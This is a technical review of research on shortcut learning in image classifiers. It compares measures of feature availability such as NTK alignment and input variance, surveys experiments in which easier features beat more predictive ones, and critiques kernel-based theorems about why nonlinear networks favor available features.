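*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (the work of Lim and colleagues) derives a measure of availability from the network's gradients. For every pair of examples, the neural tangent kernel gives a similarity, which is large if a small training step on one example would also change the network's output on the other. The measure compares these similarities with the way a feature groups the examples:

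A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

K is the table of similarities, and g lists the feature's value for each example, as +1 or −1. The numerator adds the similarities of all pairs of examples that share a value and subtracts those of all pairs that differ. In the denominator, ‖g‖² is the number of examples, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Very wide networks learn a feature faster when its alignment is high.

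A hypothetical example has four images, one for each combination of waterbird or landbird with water or forest. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with the image that shares only its background, 0.2 with the one that shares only its kind of bird, and 0 with the one that shares neither. The numerator is 4 + 2.4 − 0.8 = 5.6 for the background and 4 − 2.4 + 0.8 = 2.4 for the bird. Dividing both by 4 × 2.37 gives alignments of 0.59 for the background and 0.25 for the bird.

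The paper checked its measure against a feature whose size is easy to control, a small patch in the corner of some images of handwritten digits. The patch served as the shortcut. Its alignment rose as it grew from 1×1 to 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels, which is consistent with using area as a measure of availability. This result held for a nonlinear network.

In another experiment, however, a shortcut's alignment also rose when the shortcut matched the label more often. This can happen in the example with four images if the set instead has two waterbirds on water and two landbirds in forest. Images that share a background now also share a kind of bird, so their similarity is 1. The background's alignment rises from 0.59 to 0.71, although water is no easier to recognize than before. Alignment therefore doesn't fully separate availability from predictivity. Measuring it on a balanced set of images,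 before training starts, should remove at least this part of the problem.

The way the paper chose its shortcuts in photographs is also a problem. For Waterbirds, it constructed a label to match a trained network's test predictions, positive only for waterbirds on water, instead of measuring the background by itself. This label had a higher alignment than the true one, but that is weaker evidence than a measurement fixed in advance, because the network's own behavior determined what to measure. For the digit datasets, the paper used the color or the patch directly.

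The measure failed in one case when the paper applied it to the background itself. The experimenters made the birds 40% smaller and trained a network from scratch. The background had a lower alignment than the true label, yet the network's final answers matched the background more closely. The paper traces this to the many landbirds in the training set, which made the network start by classifying every image as a landbird. Labels that were mostly negative were close to that uniform answer and so had higher alignments. Similarly, in the example with the four different images, a feature with the same value for all four would have an alignment of 0.76, higher than that of either the bird or the background.

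The network used one feature when the measure had indicated the other. This mismatch is a defect in the measure, but it also shows that the measure is not circular.

### Share of the input variance

The simplest measure of availability is how much of the input's variance a feature accounts for, which can be computed without a network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that networks learn high-variance features first. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the leading directions of a two-layer network's kernel are close to the directions in which the data vary most, so variance can serve as a rough substitute for kernel alignment.

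In Hermann and colleagues' artificial data, a feature amplified by a factor of α adds α² times its own variance to the input. If two features are equally predictive and one is amplified twice as much as the other, the more amplified one accounts for four fifths of their combined variance.

But a feature's own variance here is 1 + m², where m is the class mean that sets its predictivity. This variance rises from 1 at a predictivity of 0.5 to 2.64 at 0.9, so a more predictive feature takes up a larger share of the total variance even at the same amplification. This isn't true of all data, since a color that is red half the time and green the other half has the same variance however well it matches the label.

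Variance also can't describe a feature such as XOR. The XOR of two independent bits is uncorrelated with either bit, so no single direction in the input corresponds to it.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose an input contains one ordinary bit and a pair of bits whose XOR matters. Shrinking the ordinary bit to a 64th of its size does not affect an ideal linear probe, just as rescaling does not affect LDA. But under gradient descent with a fixed step size, the bit's effect on a linear model's output would at first grow about 4,000 times more slowly. Making the XOR pair 64 times larger raises its amplification and variance, but a linear probe on the input still predicts the XOR no better than chance.

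Scaling a feature thus changes how fast a network learns it, but not whether an ideal probe can read it. Nesting can hide a feature from a linear probe without making the feature any smaller. A probe with enough layers could undo the nesting, because the information is still present. In practice, a nested feature will often be slower to learn as well.

No single number perfectly captures both a feature's size and its complexity. Amplification and area measure size, while the smallest network measures complexity. Code length and kernel alignment can respond to both, which makes them more useful for natural data but harder to interpret. A feature with a short code may be large or simple, and how much size affects code length depends on how the experimenter scales the activations and trains the probe.

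Some measures combine availability with predictivity. Hermann and colleagues criticized the measure called "strength" for this. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to help explain why some predictive features dominate training while others go unlearned. Multiplying a feature's scale by its class mean would have the same flaw. The product is 1 for a feature with scale 2 and mean 0.5, and also for one with scale 1 and mean 1, although their predictivities are about 69% and 84%. Such a measure might forecast very well which feature a network will use, but it couldn't show whether the network had a bias that predictivity doesn't justify.

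### What availability is a property of

The ranking of features by availability, such as color above shape or a single bit above XOR, can change even when the features stay the same.

A feature's availability depends first on the input format. If the input includes a third bit that already equals the XOR of the other two, a linear layer can read the XOR directly.

Availability also depends on the network's architecture. A fully connected network used location to tell stars from moons, but a convolutional network couldn't. In Paren's experiments, a fully connected network given 80,000 examples reliably learned parities of up to 22 bits. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, couldn't fit even an 18-bit parity with the same number of examples and training steps. The two networks also differed in size and training settings, so architecture may not account for the whole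 difference.

Training history can change which of two features is more available. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* reports an experiment in classifying cats and dogs, where most of the training cats were dark and most of the dogs were light. In a network that started from random weights, the shortcut label, based on color, had a higher alignment than the true label, and the network relied more on the shortcut. Pretraining on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, reversed both results. Marty and colleagues explain the benefit of pretraining by noting that a pretrained network already contains some of the information it needs, so it takes fewer additional bits to learn a complex feature.

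Availability therefore depends on the input format, the architecture and the training history, as well as on the feature itself. The claim that color is more available than shape is incomplete unless we specify the network and what it has already learned.

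## Experiments in which the easier feature beats the more predictive one

A network loses no accuracy on ordinary test data by relying on the easier of two equally predictive features, but it does if the other feature predicts better. Several teams have built datasets to test whether networks still rely on the easier feature in that case, and have found that this happens. How much less predictive the easier feature can be and still be favored depends heavily on the setup, and in some of the best-known examples it was no less predictive than the other feature.

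### A linear feature against XOR

In one of the simplest of these experiments, Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on their 32-bit strings. The linear feature matched the label in 50% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the XOR feature matched it in 90% of cases in every dataset. Only two of the XOR feature's 16 bits determined its value, and the other 14 were random. Hermann and Lampinen decided separately for each feature whether it would match the label, so the two features' errors were independent.

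After training, the researchers measured the network's use of each feature on strings in which the other feature no longer predicted the label. The network used the XOR when the linear feature was only weakly predictive. It shifted toward the linear feature as that feature became more predictive, and already preferred it at a predictivity of 0.8.

That switch came too early. When two yes-or-no features disagree, the more predictive one is right more often, so the best classifier always follows it. If the linear feature has a predictivity of 0.8 and the other has 0.9, the best classifier ignores the linear feature and is right 90% of the time. The Gaussian data described earlier are different because a weak feature can have an unusually high value in a particular example, so the best classifier gives it some weight.

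The mistake is less surprising in view of how little evidence the network had. It trained on only 256 strings, which divide roughly like this when the linear feature's predictivity is 0.8:

| | XOR matches the label | XOR does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Linear feature matches | 184 | 20 |
| Linear feature does not match | 46 | 5 |

The features disagree on about 66 strings, and only those strings show which feature is more predictive. The XOR is right on 46 of them. The network also has to find which of the 120 possible pairs of bits matters.

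The network may not have learned the XOR very well. When the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.65, the network learned that feature first and then partly replaced it with the XOR, but at the end it still used the XOR less than 80% of the time. If a network computes the XOR correctly for 80% of strings, its result matches the label in only 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), so a linear feature with a predictivity of 0.8 is more accurate. The difficulty of the XOR did outweigh its predictivity, but possibly because 256 strings were too few to make the XOR usable. Hermann and Lampinen also ran each condition only five times, so the exact point of the switch is uncertain.

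### Losing accuracy to an easy feature

Shah and colleagues dealt with this problem by checking that their networks could learn the difficult features when no easier one was present. Each of their examples consisted of 50 numbers. One was a simple but noisy feature. It was above 0.1 for positive examples and below −0.1 for negative ones, except in 10% of examples, where it fell in between regardless of class. A single threshold at zero therefore classifies 95% of examples correctly. Each of the other 49 features placed the examples in seven bands that alternated between the classes. Using any one of these features takes six thresholds but classifies every example correctly.

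Networks trained on 40,000 examples with only the banded features reached about 100% test accuracy. Adding the noisy feature to the training data lowered test accuracy to between 94.0% and 94.9%. Randomizing the noisy feature reduced accuracy to chance, so the networks were using one imperfect feature instead of 49 perfect ones. Poor training settings are unlikely to explain this, because Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each of six network sizes. These included the combination that had worked for the banded features alone, and they kept whichever did best on validation data.

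Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks had evidently memorized most of the examples that the noisy feature misclassified, although any of the banded features would have classified them correctly.

This is strong evidence that an easy feature can lower accuracy even on data like the training data. But the banded features are unusually hard to detect. The bands are symmetrical around zero, and Shah and colleagues chose the number of examples in each so that both classes had the same variance. The classes therefore can't be told apart by a banded feature's mean or variance. XOR is similar, since neither bit alone helps predict the class. Most natural features are probably not like this. A network that has only partly learned to recognize a bird's shape can already do better than chance, and further training can build on that. The two experiments may therefore overstate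 how easily a simple feature displaces a complex one in photographs.

Shah and colleagues also tested a noisier version, in which the simple feature was right only 75% of the time. The networks still relied on it, and combining the answers of up to ten of them didn't help, because they all made the same mistakes. The 95% experiment is better evidence, even though the apparent loss of accuracy is much larger in this one. Here the experimenters deliberately used a training set small enough for the networks to overfit. With the same number of examples, networks trained only on five-band features, which are simpler than seven-band ones, also reached only about 75%, so the networks probably couldn't have gotten much more out of the seven-band features.

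### When the features predict equally well

The best-known result from the same work comes from pictures in which the easy feature, a handwritten digit, was no less predictive than the harder one, a small photograph. Shah and colleagues stacked the digit on top of the photograph, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such pictures. Replacing the photographs at random did not affect how well the networks separated the classes, but replacing the digits reduced them to nearly random guessing. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

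One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone, so the experiment shows how completely a network can ignore a second good feature. But the digits were easier to use and also led to slightly better accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that networks will use an easier feature over a more predictive one.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the experiment with all ten digits, each paired with its own class of photograph, and also found that the network relied mainly on the digit. Adding more complex features to the data doesn't seem to make a network use them. In a synthetic dataset where every feature was perfectly predictive, Shah and colleagues' networks relied on one simple feature and ignored 249 complex ones.

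In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared more than two cues at once. They trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose color, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. One class might consist only of small red squares at a particular angle. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed these properties freely. With three classes, a network that used only color would give the label associated with the object's color on 100% of the test pictures, and the label associated with each other property on 33.3%.

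A fully connected network and a vision transformer came close to this pattern. A convolutional network also relied mostly on color, but made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The results varied little across ten runs. The area of the cues doesn't explain the preference for color over shape, because an object's color and shape occupy the same pixels.

Scimeca and colleagues also measured how difficult each cue was to learn, by finding the smallest network of one type that could learn it with less than 1% training error. Color took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters could not learn orientation. This order matches the convolutional network's order of preference. Because the measurements did not depend on which cue the network preferred, the match is better evidence for an effect of availability than the preference alone.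 However, with only four cues, the orders could match partly by luck.

Scimeca and colleagues did a similar experiment with photographs of faces, in which ethnicity, gender and age predicted the label equally well. All three types of network used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. They suggest that the networks were drawn to skin color, but the experiment didn't separate skin color from other visible differences. None of the three labeled cues fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used a cue that nobody had labeled.

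A network can also abandon a difficult feature it has already learned. Scimeca and colleagues took networks that used shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights, and retrained them on data where all the cues matched. The more they disturbed the weights, the more the networks switched to color, whereas networks that had started with color kept using it. Shah and colleagues mixed the weights of a random network with those of a network that used banded features, then trained the result further on data with a linear feature. If the trained network contributed half or less of the mixture, the resulting network used only the linear feature. With no random weights mixed in, the network kept using the banded features but also began to use the linear one.

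### Making the weaker feature larger

Most of these experiments compare a few hand-picked features. Hermann and colleagues instead varied both predictivity and amplification over a grid of values in their artificial data, keeping the core feature's predictivity at 0.9. They trained networks eight layers deep and 128 units wide on 3,200 examples, and averaged the bias over ten runs at each point of the grid.

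When the shortcut feature was as predictive as the other feature, the networks relied more on whichever was amplified more. The optimal classifier uses both features equally in this case, so any positive bias means that the network relies more on the shortcut. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the bias remained positive even when the shortcut was less predictive. The pattern was similar when the correlation between the features' noise was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6.

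A positive bias doesn't necessarily mean that a network follows the shortcut in most conflicts. One network that Hermann and colleagues show in detail had a shortcut bias of 0.53. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal classifier has a reliance of about −0.7, so a bias of 0.53 would correspond to a reliance of about −0.15. Such a network would follow the shortcut at a little over 40% of the conflicting probe points, far more than the optimal classifier's 16% but still a minority. At this predictivity, a network follows the shortcut in most conflicts only if its bias exceeds about 0.7.

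Hermann and colleagues summarize the grid by writing that "Availability can override predictivity." But the grid measures overuse, and a network can overuse the less predictive feature without that feature dominating.

Some of these effects appeared at extreme ratios. The experiments on depth used a ratio of 64, with the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85. At that ratio, the shortcut accounts for about 99.97% of the two features' combined variance. Few photographs are likely to contain a useful core feature that faint. Training was also fairly short, at 100 passes through the data, or about 5,000 weight updates. A feature at a 64th of the shortcut's scale takes longer to learn, so more training might have removed some of the bias. Slow learning is probably not the whole explanation, though, because small features are slow to learn in linear networks too, and those had less bias than nonlinear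 networks on data with a ratio of 32.

The bias increased with the network's depth when the data stayed the same. This is a reason to doubt that a more powerful network will automatically make better use of the core feature. Depth itself may not be the cause, though, because changing the depth also changes how quickly a network trains, and a learning rate that suits two layers may not suit eight.

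Nesting, which passes a feature through random nonlinear layers, had a similar effect to amplification. Hermann and colleagues nested the core feature under one or more of these layers, deeper than the shortcut, and the networks preferred the shortcut. The core feature's size can't explain this result, because the layers should leave its vector at least as long as the shortcut's. The experiment therefore supports the idea that complexity affects availability separately from scale.

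But the nesting result comes from only three runs per setting, and the optimal classifier had an advantage because it received the two original feature values, while the network had to recover the buried one from examples. Hermann and colleagues don't describe a control that trains the network on the difficult feature alone, as Shah and colleagues did, so it is hard to tell whether the network ignored a core feature it could have learned or couldn't recover it from 3,200 examples.

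### Larger objects in pictures

Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, to classify pictures of a circle and a square from the colors of the two shapes. This test is more realistic because the differences in size are modest. When both colors had a predictivity of 0.9, the network's bias toward the circle grew as the circle became larger than the square. When the circle covered four times the square's area, the network was biased toward it even if its color was less predictive than the square's.

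Four times the area is an amplification ratio of only about 2, so the effect of scale doesn't require ratios as large as 64, at least for this network. However, the pictures are very plain, with two objects and nothing else to learn, and the circle was always the shortcut.

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on pictures made from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four colored circles. Each class combined two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and had 300 training pictures. They then showed the network pictures that paired features from different classes and recorded which feature its answer followed. The network tended to follow the feature with more pixels. When they made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed.

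With the number of pixels matched, Wolff and Wolff found no strong preference for color, shape or texture. This seems to contradict Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks overwhelmingly preferred color to shape. The difference may come from how the cues appeared. Wolff and Wolff's colors and shapes were separate objects, and a network could recognize a plus sign from a fairly fixed arrangement of pixels. In Scimeca and colleagues' pictures, color and shape belonged to the same object, and the network had to recognize the shape at many positions. Anyone claiming that networks generally prefer color to shape would have to specify such details.

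Wolff and Wolff also varied predictivity, but kept the number of pixels constant when they did, so they never tested whether a large feature could beat a more predictive small one. They defined predictivity as how often a feature appeared in pictures of its class, which is closer to prevalence. Hermann and colleagues did test size against predictivity.

Networks sometimes learn the smaller feature. Wolff and Wolff repeated an experiment by Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) in which each handwritten digit came with a single extra pixel whose position indicated the class. The pixel and the digit were equally predictive, and the digit covered far more of the picture, but the network learned the pixel. When Jacobsen and colleagues removed the pixel from the test pictures, accuracy fell to 13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

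Wolff and Wolff attribute this to the variety of handwriting. The pixel for a given class is always in the same place, whereas people write a 7 in many ways. They tested this explanation by training only on digits close to the average for their class. As the digits became more uniform, the network became more accurate on digits without the pixel and less accurate on the pixel without a digit. Choosing typical digits also reduces the number of different examples, which may have contributed to the result. Still, the experiment is a clear counterexample to any account of availability based on area alone, and it suggests that a feature's consistency across examples also matters.

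Wolff and Wolff propose a formula that combines these influences by subtracting several kinds of noise from the number of pixels. They don't specify how to weight each kind, so the formula can't predict how many pixels would make up for a given loss of predictivity.

### Birds, faces and backgrounds

An optimal classifier's behavior is harder to determine for natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds images in which the kind of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and varied how often the background matched the label. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose on test images whose background matched the bird and fell on those whose background conflicted with it. Both changes were much larger than they would be for an optimal classifier.

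The optimal classifier in this comparison started from the correct values of both features, so it should follow the bird in every conflict as long as the background's predictivity is below 0.99. The network had to learn to recognize the birds from 1,200 images, without pretraining. It probably made many mistakes, and its guesses about the bird would then have predicted the label with much less than 99% accuracy. Some use of the background could have made up for those mistakes.

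The same objection is stronger for Hermann and colleagues' other dataset, CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The core feature was whether the person was labeled attractive, and the other feature was whether the person was smiling. The network relied more on smiling when smiling was more predictive in training, and it again relied on smiling more than the optimal classifier did. But attractiveness is a matter of opinion, so even an excellent network could not always predict the label from the photograph, while a smile is much easier to identify. The excess reliance on smiling may therefore reflect uncertainty about the core feature as well as a preference for an easy one.

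In both datasets, the only evidence that the background or the smile was more available is the networks' excess reliance on it. Hermann and colleagues avoided this circularity in their next experiments by changing the Waterbirds images directly, in the ways described earlier. For each kind of change, they trained at least 500 networks and tested them on birds against conflicting backgrounds.

The networks classified more birds correctly when the birds were larger or when the background was partly missing, gray, blurred or noisy. Hermann and colleagues also used several methods to estimate which parts of an image affected the answers of two networks, one trained on birds that filled 40% of the image and the other on birds that filled 80%. The network trained on the smaller birds responded mainly to the background, while the one trained on the larger birds responded mainly to the birds.

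These results are good evidence that properties of the image other than the nominal correlation with the label affect what a network uses, but some are hard to interpret more precisely. Enlarging a bird makes it easier to see but also hides the background, so the experiment can't show which change matters. Severe noise or blur may also lower the background's real predictivity. This is less of a problem when comparing gray and colored backgrounds, since a forest and a lake usually remain recognizable in gray, though color may still resolve some doubtful cases.

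Hermann and colleagues repeated the manipulations with a network pretrained on ImageNet. It was also sensitive to the background, though they report that pretraining helped. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from pretraining, because the networks also differed in other ways. The pretrained network was a ResNet-50, and they trained only its final layer. The others were smaller ResNet-18s that learned all their weights from the bird images. A fairer comparison would use the same architecture and train the same layers in both cases.

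### Photographs without a planted shortcut

Nearly all of these datasets are artificial in some way. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Researchers build images from digits, objects or backgrounds so that they can specify the features exactly. But the effect may depend on combinations of features that rarely occur elsewhere.

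In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied existing image collections and divided each image by spatial frequency instead. Low frequencies contain gradual changes across an image, such as shading, and high frequencies contain fine detail. The collections included microscope images of tissue and photographs of fabrics and of the ground, in which fine patterns matter more than the outlines of objects. The largest had 350,000 images, so the results don't depend on a tiny training set.

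They first measured which frequencies a trained network used, by removing one narrow band at a time from the test images. Most of its accuracy depended on a few of the lowest frequencies. They then trained new networks with the lowest frequencies removed from both training and test images. Accuracy on images from the same source improved by up to 10%, and the networks made more use of fine detail. Convolutional networks and vision transformers gave similar results.

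Removing the low frequencies from an image can't add information about its label, and a network that receives the whole image could in principle learn to ignore those frequencies. If it does worse than a network that never receives them, it has failed to use the available information well. This conclusion doesn't require an estimate of the optimal classifier.

Tests on altered images fit the same interpretation. Artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks by as much as 70%, while a mild blur, which mainly removes fine detail, had little effect. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy on the foggy images by up to 40%. Şirin and colleagues also found the problem in some large pretrained networks, but little of it in others.

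Low frequencies make up most of the variation in a typical image, so they are plausibly more available by a measure that doesn't depend on the networks' behavior. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* makes a similar argument about color. In its version of Colored MNIST, where color matched the label only 90% of the time, color accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the images.

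The improvement could have causes other than an easier feature beating a better one. Removing the low frequencies also removes differences in lighting and shading that a network could memorize, so it may work partly by reducing overfitting. It also changes the relative scale of what remains in the input, which can make training easier. Şirin and colleagues infer that fine detail is more predictive from the higher accuracy of the networks trained without low frequencies, not from a separate measurement of each feature's predictivity. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that low frequencies reduce accuracy on real photographs than that they do so because they are easier to learn.

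How much accuracy networks lose by relying on low frequencies also depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, removing the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by only 0.6%, not much more than the variation between runs. The networks also relied mostly on the lower frequencies here, but those frequencies seem useful enough for recognizing whole objects that relying on them does little harm.

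## Why nonlinear networks favor available features, and whether linear ones do

Hermann and colleagues argue that networks favor available features because their units are nonlinear. To test this, they trained three versions of a network on the same data from the same starting weights. In the first version, each hidden unit passed on its weighted sum unchanged. In the second, the units applied ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, and in the third they applied tanh. The core and shortcut features each had a predictivity of 0.9, so an optimal classifier would use them equally, but the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much as the core feature.

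The ReLU and tanh networks were more biased toward the shortcut than the linear network. Hermann and colleagues then varied the shortcut's amplification and predictivity in networks with a single hidden layer. The linear networks were relatively unbiased, while the ReLU and tanh networks were biased toward the shortcut.

A linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs no matter how many layers it has, so comparing it with nonlinear networks is a natural way to find out what nonlinearity adds. But all the networks were trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, and different units can learn at different speeds. The result therefore doesn't show whether the networks would still differ if they were trained until they stopped changing.

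### The kernel account

Hermann and colleagues explain the difference with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output for another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so its initial form determines what the network learns.

They first simplify the input. Their kernels depend only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, and the random patterns that carry the two features are nearly perpendicular. The list of 100 numbers can therefore be replaced by two:

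x = (α_s·s, α_c·c)

The positive class is centered at v = (α_s·m, α_c·M) and the negative class at −v. As before, α_s and α_c are the amplifications, and m and M are the class means that determine the features' predictivities.

For a linear network, the kernel k(x, z) is the dot product x·z. For a two-layer ReLU network, Hermann and colleagues use

k(x, z) = |x|·|z|·h(u)

h(u) = (1/π)·[u·(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]

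where u is the cosine of the angle between x and z. To make the calculation manageable, they replace h(u) with a quadratic function, about 0.265·(1 + u)².

The next step is to find the kernel's eigenfunctions. An eigenfunction φ assigns a number to every input in such a way that averaging these numbers over the data, weighted by the kernel, gives back the same function multiplied by a constant:

average over z of k(x, z)·φ(z) = λ·φ(x)

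The constant λ is the eigenvalue, and it sets the speed of learning. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, under squared-error loss the part of the error along an eigenfunction shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. So a network learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

Theorem 1 covers the linear kernel. If the noise within each class is very small, the kernel has only one eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue:

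φ(x) = v·x / |v|²

Theorem 2 covers the approximate ReLU kernel, which has two such eigenfunctions with equal eigenvalues:

φ₁(x) = |x|·(1 + cos²θ) / (2|v|)

φ₂(x) = v·x / |v|²

Here θ is the angle between x and v. The second function is the same as the linear network's, and the first is new. When the labels are 1 and 0, the trained network's prediction in either case is

f(x) = ½·Σ φᵢ(x)·φᵢ(v)

To measure how much this prediction depends on each feature, Hermann and colleagues multiply the features' scales by b_s and b_c. This moves the class center to v′ = (b_s·α_s·m, b_c·α_c·M) and gives a modified prediction:

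g(x) = ½·Σ φᵢ(x)·φᵢ(v′)

They then compute the alignment γ between f and g, which is the average of their product over the data, divided by the sizes of both functions. An alignment of 1 means f and g are the same apart from a constant factor. The sensitivity to the shortcut, ζ_s, is a derivative of γ with respect to b_s, evaluated where nothing has been rescaled. The sensitivity to the core feature, ζ_c, is defined the same way. If the first derivatives have the same size for both features, Hermann and colleagues compare higher derivatives in turn until they find a difference.

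By Theorem 3, a linear network's two sensitivities are equal at every order, so it has no bias. By Theorem 4, a ReLU network's sensitivities are equal up to the eighth derivative and differ at the ninth:

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670·(α_s·m·α_c·M)⁸·(α_s²·m² − α_c²·M²) / |v|¹⁸

Only the last bracket in the numerator can be negative, so it determines which feature the network favors. When the shortcut is the more available feature, the network favors it if

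α_s/α_c > M/m

In words, the shortcut wins once its advantage in amplification exceeds the core feature's advantage in class mean. With a core predictivity of 0.9, the thresholds are:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | Class mean m | Amplification ratio needed | Equivalent ratio of areas in a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.85 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
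| 0.60 | 0.25 | 5.06 | 25.6 |

By this formula, a modest difference in scale can outweigh a large difference in predictivity. But the experiments on activation functions and depth used ratios of 32 and 64, far above any of these thresholds, so their results fit the formula but would also fit many others. A better test would check whether the favored feature changes near a ratio of 1.24 when the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85. In the picture experiments, the circle covered at most five times the square's area, which is above the threshold for a predictivity of 0.85 but below the one for 0.70. Those experiments used an 18-layer convolutional network, though, and the formula applies to two fully connected layers.

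A network can show shortcut bias without crossing the theorem's threshold. The theorem compares the network's sensitivity to the two features, while shortcut bias is measured against the optimal classifier. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the shortcut about two fifths of the core feature's weight. A network that gave it four fifths would overuse the shortcut considerably but still favor the core feature.

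### Why the linear theorem proves little

Theorem 3 follows from the way Hermann and colleagues define sensitivity. With a single eigenfunction, f and g must both be multiples of it, and so

g(x) = f(x)·(v·v′)/|v|²

Rescaling a feature only multiplies the prediction by a constant, and the alignment divides that constant out. γ therefore stays at 1 however large b_s or b_c is, and all its derivatives are zero, so the two sensitivities are equal only because both are zero. The linear network's prediction is a weighted sum of both features, but the network would count as relying on neither if the sensitivities measured reliance.

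The weights in that sum are far from unbiased. Written in terms of the original features, the prediction is proportional to

α_s²·m·s + α_c²·M·c

With equal predictivities and an amplification ratio of 32, the shortcut gets 1,024 times the core feature's weight. On the grid of 900 probe points, a classifier with these weights would follow the shortcut wherever the two features conflict and have a shortcut bias of 1, but the real linear networks did nearly the opposite.

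This mismatch arises because the theory assumes the noise is vanishingly small. Without noise, every positive example lies at v and every negative one at −v, so both features predict the label perfectly, whatever their means. Many weighted sums then fit the data equally well, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one whose weights are proportional to v, which favors the larger feature. In the real data, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the class means are at most 1.28. Most of these weighted sums then fit worse than the best one, so the data determine the weights.

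The small-noise assumption also removes the correlation between the features' noise from the formulas, although the optimal weights depend heavily on it.

Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations with a simulation that used the exact ReLU kernel and real noise, and found the same pattern as the theory. But the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, while the class means were 1 for one feature and 10 or 0.1 for the other. Even the smallest mean was ten standard deviations from zero, so every feature predicted the class essentially perfectly. The simulation supports the quadratic approximation but doesn't test the theory at predictivities of 0.85 or 0.9.

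### What the ReLU theorem depends on

A different problem with Theorem 4 is that the sensitivities differ only at the ninth derivative. Suppose the product of scale and class mean is twice as large for the shortcut as for the core feature, so that the network is more sensitive to the shortcut by the theorem's measure. By the formulas above, doubling the shortcut's scale lowers the alignment from 1 by about 0.00000001. Doubling the core feature's scale lowers it by about 0.00000024, or 23 times as much. Both changes are tiny, and the larger one comes from the core feature, which the network supposedly relies on less.

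If the features shrink instead, the order reverses. The alignment depends only on the ratio of b_s to b_c, so halving the shortcut has the same effect as doubling the core feature. A larger ninth derivative therefore means that the prediction is more sensitive to the shortcut when the shortcut shrinks and less sensitive when it grows.

The theorem also depends on coding the labels as 1 and 0. The extra eigenfunction φ₁ has the same value at x and −x, so it can't distinguish the two class centers. Instead, it raises the output for both, which lets the network produce 1 for one class and 0 for the other. With labels of +1 and −1, which Hermann and colleagues use when describing their artificial data, the two classes' contributions to φ₁ cancel. Only φ₂ is left, and the ReLU network's sensitivities become zero at every order, as they are for the linear network.

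This cancellation also occurs without the quadratic approximation. The exact function satisfies h(u) − h(−u) = u, so the part of the ReLU kernel that distinguishes x from −x is an ordinary dot product. In the artificial data, the negative class is a mirror image of the positive one. With enough such data and labels of +1 and −1, a very wide two-layer ReLU network without bias units would therefore learn a linear function, and the fixed-kernel theory gives no reason to expect it to be more biased than a linear network. The difference in the experiments may come from something the theory leaves out, such as changes in the hidden units during training, or from how the labels were coded.

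The kernel that Hermann and colleagues use is also incomplete. It describes a network in which only the output weights train and the hidden weights stay at their random starting values. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* gives the full kernel for a two-layer ReLU network, in which the square root in h(u) is multiplied by ½. The full kernel gives the same cancellation, so using it doesn't fix the argument.

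Finally, the theory covers only two layers and ReLU units, so it can't explain why bias increased with depth or why tanh networks were also biased. Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is inevitable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and absent in a linear one. Their experiments support a difference between the two, but the theorems don't establish why it exists.

### A linear model is unbiased at the end

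A fully trained linear network has no bias toward more available features because, like the optimal classifier, it can cancel any rescaling of a feature by adjusting that feature's weight. The same weighted sums remain possible, with the same error on every example, so the solution with the lowest squared error makes the same decisions as before.

For two balanced classes with the same Gaussian noise, this least-squares solution is also the optimal classifier. Hermann and colleagues computed their optimal baseline, linear discriminant analysis, with a least-squares solver. Training a linear network on squared error minimizes the same loss over the same set of functions. If training reaches the minimum, the network's shortcut bias should be zero at any level of amplification.

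This argument holds only if the data determine a single best solution, which they do here because both features are noisy. The noise doesn't have to be small, and the network doesn't have to be infinitely wide.

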